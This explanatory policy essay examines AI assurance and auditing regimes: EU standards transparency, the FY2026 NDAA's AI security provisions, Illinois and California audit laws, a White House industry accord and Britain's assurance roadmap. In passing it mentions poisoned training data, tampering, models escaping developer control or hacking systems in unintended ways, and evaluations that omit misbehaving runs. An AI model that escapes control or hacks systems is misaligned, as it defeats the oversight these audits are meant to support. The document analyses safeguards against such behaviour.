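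In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only to standards it has cited in the Official Journal, so drafts and minutes can stay confidential. Outsiders may comment during the enquiry, but by then the drafters have made many of the important choices. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

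NIST usually publishes drafts of its guidance for public comment. In 2025 it also began piloting "zero drafts", for which it collects public views, writes a first text and passes it to a private standards body. This gives outsiders an earlier say, but the private body can still rewrite the text. Companies may also have more influence over voluntary guidance than over law, because NIST depends on them to adopt it.

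Publishing the experts' affiliations and the consultants' clients would be an easy improvement in Europe and need not slow the drafting. Some experts might prefer to withdraw, which would hurt a committee already behind schedule. But if the tunnel company's consultant had helped to decide how far performance may drop in haze, the people who drive through the tunnel would have good reason to want to know.

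## Purchasing rules, audit laws and the market for AI assurance

Even if Europe's committee finishes its robustness standard, there must be demand for the evidence it calls for. Governments can create that demand by refusing to buy systems without evidence or by requiring companies to hire auditors. They can also support the firms that supply the evidence and hope that customers follow. In September 2025, Britain published a plan to support such firms. That December, Congress told the Pentagon to set security terms for the AI it buys, and Illinois and California passed audit laws in 2026. Most of these measures have not yet led to a contract clause or an audit.

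### What the Pentagon has to ask of its suppliers

Congress sets much of American defence policy through a yearly authorisation act. Section 1513 of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of security standards and best practices for the AI the department acquires. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI laws, the framework must cover topics including insider threats, staff training, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring.

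Security has to be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could cause. The most capable AI systems take priority because skilled attackers are likely to want them most. Contractors that handle these systems may have to protect them about as well as the government protects its own national security systems.

The maker of the unmanned supply truck might have to secure the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training), check where the training photographs came from and report security breaches. These steps would help protect the classifier, but they wouldn't show that it detects people at dusk.

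The two subjects overlap. A requirement on poisoned data could lead a buyer to ask for the kind of voting guarantee described under AI Forge, which would be evidence about the classifier itself. It is less clear whether "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems" includes a sticker beside the road, which changes the camera's input but not the system, so the framework will need to specify this.

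Section 1533 of the same act comes closer to testing how well a model works. According to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, the section sets up a team to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses, and guidance for evaluating future ones. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues that the purchasing rules will give vendors a market incentive to build in security from the start. HACMS was based on much the same theory, but with proofs instead of security controls.

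### How the framework becomes a contract clause

Section 1513 requires the Secretary to bind contractors to the framework by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's rulebook for contracts, or taking similar action. Contracting officers then put the new clause into contracts, and companies that sign them must comply. A company that falsely claims to comply risks losing the contract and facing a fraud case.

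The duty covers any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the department's AI under a contract or other agreement, so it would include a cloud company that only stores the truck's classifier. The protected technology includes the finished model, source code, training data and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. A company that writes test tools for the truck could therefore have to meet the security rules. This is sensible because an attacker who can alter the test tool can hide a poisoned classifier.

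Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework is also meant to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' computer security. CMMC's history is a useful guide to what may happen next. From the end of 2017, contractors with sensitive information on their networks had to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, but the Pentagon mostly accepted their word that they did, and many did not. The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019, with outside assessors for much of the more sensitive work, and began putting it into contracts in November 2025.

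If the AI clause took as long, it would arrive around the end of 2031. Extending a working scheme should be quicker than building one, but Congress set no deadline for the framework or the clause. It asked only for a status update to congressional committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and that update need not be public.

The neighbouring section 1512 has firmer dates. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) summarises it as requiring a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report to Congress by 31 August 2026. The report should describe current practices, gaps, commercial products that protect AI while it runs, and any extra powers or money the department needs. Three weeks before the deadline, the department had not yet sent the report, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. By early December 2026, the department did not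 appear to have published the section 1513 framework or a contract clause based on it. Purchasing officers can still write their own security terms into contracts, but suppliers then face different terms from each office.

Congress also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of each requirement against the harm of slowing AI development. This is reasonable, because a requirement that kept useful systems out of service for years would be a poor one. But any programme manager in a hurry can also use it to argue for a weaker clause. The Orange Book's purchasing rules failed through a long series of waivers that each looked reasonable, and this law gives the same kind of reasoning a legal basis.

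### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to put safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill, SB 315, passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

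The audit duty in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Act covers catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The threshold for such a risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

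From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. An outside auditor checks compliance every year. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and set out the audit's methods and the information the auditor looked at.

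So the auditor mainly compares a company's conduct with the company's own promises. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that correctly answers more than 60% of 200 questions about making a biological weapon, and its new model answers 55% correctly. The auditor can confirm that the developer asked the questions, marked them fairly and followed its rule. But if the 200 questions are a random sample of the possible ones, the 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the model's true rate could be 62%, above the threshold. The Act does not settle whether the developer should have allowed for that error, or whether 60% was a sensible threshold.

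Still, having an outsider check that a company keeps its promises has some value. A developer may weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Critics can then publicly challenge a lax threshold, and the outside check gives them more confidence that the company applies a strict one.

The rules on who may audit are loose. The state doesn't license or approve auditors, but they need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, where accountants have spent decades agreeing on how to check a company's accounts. No comparable body of practice exists for checking a threshold on biological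 weapons.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For larger companies, embarrassment will probably matter more than the fine.

### California regulates the auditors

California's two laws of 9 September 2026 mainly regulate AI auditors and do not require developers to have an audit. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organisation" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Designated organisations will report every year on their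 methods and on funding changes that affect their independence.

The law explicitly doesn't require any developer to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary. An early draft gave developers a stronger reason to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which keeps the earlier versions, a developer sued for injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if a designated private body had certified its model. The person suing could have won only by overcoming that presumption.

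That draft would probably have led many developers to buy certificates. They would have wanted the legal protection at the lowest price and with the least scrutiny, so certifiers would have been under pressure to be lenient. In the final law, a proper audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit. This is fairer to people who have been hurt, but it gives developers little reason to pay for an audit, and some may fear that a critical report would be used against them in court.

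The legislature also narrowed its definition of an audit. *SB 813*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, defines audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard", separate from checks that a system obeys the law. The final definition covers only the internal controls, processes and systems a company needs to comply with state law.

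AB 1405 uses the same definition and sets up a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must list their qualifications and the standards they apply, and give the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. There is no exam, and the state will publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. Complaints from the public can lead to an investigation and removal from the register.

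The most useful part of AB 1405 may be the rule that every report describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gap in access or evidence. This list helps readers judge a clean report, which is much weaker if the audit had serious gaps.

The two states' laws are poorly aligned. Illinois's first audits are due a year before California's register opens, and Illinois doesn't require its auditors to be listed on it. Developers could still choose a California-designated organisation for their Illinois audits, and that may be the main early use of the designation.

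### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement that includes a provision for outside auditors. It adds no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Under the accord quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and have an internal team check that its controls work. An external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls independently. A committee of independent directors will receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories say that "it may make sense to codify these steps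 into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

The accord is more specific than the Illinois Act in one respect, because companies promise controls to ensure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. An auditor could test whether the models behave this way. But the auditor's stated job is to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write standards and best practices themselves.

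| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to hire an auditor | Large developers of the biggest models | Nobody, under these laws | Six signatories, by promise |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
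| Who qualifies | Anyone with demonstrated competence and no financial interest | Registered auditors, with a separate status for proven experts | An "independent" auditor or evaluator |
| Who sees the result | The public, with redactions | The audited company | A committee of the board |
| Start | 2028 | Criteria by 2028, register by 2029 | September 2026 |

The accord's advantage is speed. If the six companies hire serious auditors in 2027, Illinois will have working examples to copy when its own audits begin. However, the public may never find out if the companies choose lenient auditors instead.

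### Britain starts with the suppliers

The British government's roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, aims to make auditors better but does not require anyone to buy an audit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying assurance methods or accrediting the firms that use them, but thought the underlying technical standards were too immature. It decided to start with the people who do the assurance, and planned a consortium of professional bodies, standards bodies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assurer needs. These would be a first step towards professional certification or registration later.

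This order makes sense because a profession can agree that its members should understand statistics and disclose conflicts of interest long before it agrees on a pass mark for robustness. The danger is that people could be certified for knowing the code of ethics without ever having tested a model.

The consortium's other task is to work out what information assurers need from the companies they examine. In the truck example, an assurer might only need to send photographs to the classifier and read its answers. To check for poisoned data, the assurer would also want the training set. Companies hesitate to hand such things over because they worry about trade secrets, privacy and theft. A shared guideline could at least save each pair of companies from negotiating from scratch.

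The department's market figures come from a 2024 study that drew on an industry survey, interviews and economic analysis. The study estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, with about 12,600 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is roughly sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services. It projected that the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to growth. To reach that size, the market would have to grow about 18.5% a year for eleven years.

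I would be careful with the first figure as well as the second.

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in AI assurance. The rest included consultancies and AI developers with many other lines of business, so the market total depends heavily on how much of their work the study counted as assurance. If a consultancy relabels its ordinary compliance work as AI assurance, the measured market grows even though no AI system has become more dependable.

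The £11 million innovation fund is small, at about 1% of the market's annual value. It may still matter, because firms have little reason to pay for new methods themselves. The department planned to open the fund to applications in spring 2026, so results are unlikely before 2027.

### Better evidence or more certificates

A sign that the evidence is getting better would be an audit that could have found a problem if there was one. The number of audits and the size of the market don't show whether the evidence is improving. The Pentagon's "C2 by '92" policy increased the number of Orange Book ratings, but the rated products later withstood attack no better than others.

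Suppose a developer ran 40 safety evaluations last year and made a serious mistake in 4 of them, such as leaving out the runs in which the model misbehaved. An auditor who only reads the summaries will probably find none of these. If the auditor picks 5 evaluations at random and repeats them, the chance of missing all 4 bad ones is:

(35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.57

With 15 repeats, the chance falls to about 14%. All of these audits might end in the same signed statement of compliance, although the last is far stronger evidence. Illinois requires the published report to describe the auditor's methods, so readers may be able to tell the audits apart if the developer doesn't redact the relevant details.

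### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Illinois, California and the White House accord all let the developer choose its auditor. Illinois and California forbid fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has an incentive to report what the client wants. Illinois makes this worse by creating so few clients. An audit firm with four of them can lose a quarter of its income by offending one.

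Pollution auditing offers good evidence that auditors' conflicts of interest matter and can be fixed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for some plants. Those plants got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then cut their emissions.

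Illinois could copy much of this. The state already plans to charge large developers their share of the cost of running the Act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors. The main obstacle is that the risk from an AI model is harder to measure than pollution, so a second auditor could disagree with the first even if both are honest. Random assignment also helps little if only two or three firms can do the work competently.

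California chose more conventional safeguards. Auditors may not review their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had an important role at the developer in the work being audited. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals to seek or accept such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can apply soon after signing a favourable report. A longer ban would make it harder to recruit scarce experts, many of whom would like to work for an AI company one day, but the prospect of such a job might also affect their judgement.

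### What auditors are allowed to see

The Illinois Act gives auditors access to all the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require auditors to read these on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. It has good reasons for some of these restrictions, because each extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft, and the Pentagon's new rules are partly meant to prevent such leaks.

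The Act doesn't explicitly give auditors the right to run the model. An auditor could argue that repeating an evaluation is necessary to check compliance, and a developer could reply that the records are enough. As a reasonable compromise, the auditor could choose the tests and watch the developer run them on the developer's own secure computers. Nobody would have to copy the weights, though the auditor would need to confirm that the tested model was the one on sale.

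### The cost for small firms

Illinois's revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the audit. The Pentagon's rules have no such threshold. A security programme costing $200,000 a year would take 20% of the revenue of a firm with sales of $1 million, but only 0.02% for one with sales of $1 billion. Some of the best assurance tools come from small companies, so a burdensome clause could drive away the suppliers the Pentagon most needs. Friedman (2025) reports in *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement* that the Senate committee's July 2025 version of the act also called for a report on how small businesses were coping with the Pentagon's existing cyber certification.

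Section 1513 is a partial remedy because its requirements must be narrowly tailored to each contractor's work. A firm that only labels photographs for the truck shouldn't need the same defences as the one that stores the finished classifier. Companies could also save money by using one audit for several purposes. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept existing reports that meet its requirements, and Illinois will let developers follow an equivalent federal regime if one is created.

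Small auditors have their own costs. Software companies warned in 2025 that audits were expensive and the field still immature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025). The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an official estimate that running that year's version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law lets the state recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If the scheme cost $5 million a year, recovering all of it would require $100,000 a year from each auditor if 50 registered, or $10,000 if 500 did.

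California gives accountancy firms easier terms by treating them as meeting its rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards, which cover competence and conflicts of interest. These firms know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, and they can afford the fee. A five-person laboratory that knows how to break a classifier may decide that registration isn't worth the money. Most of California's auditors would then be able to read a test report but not repeat the test.
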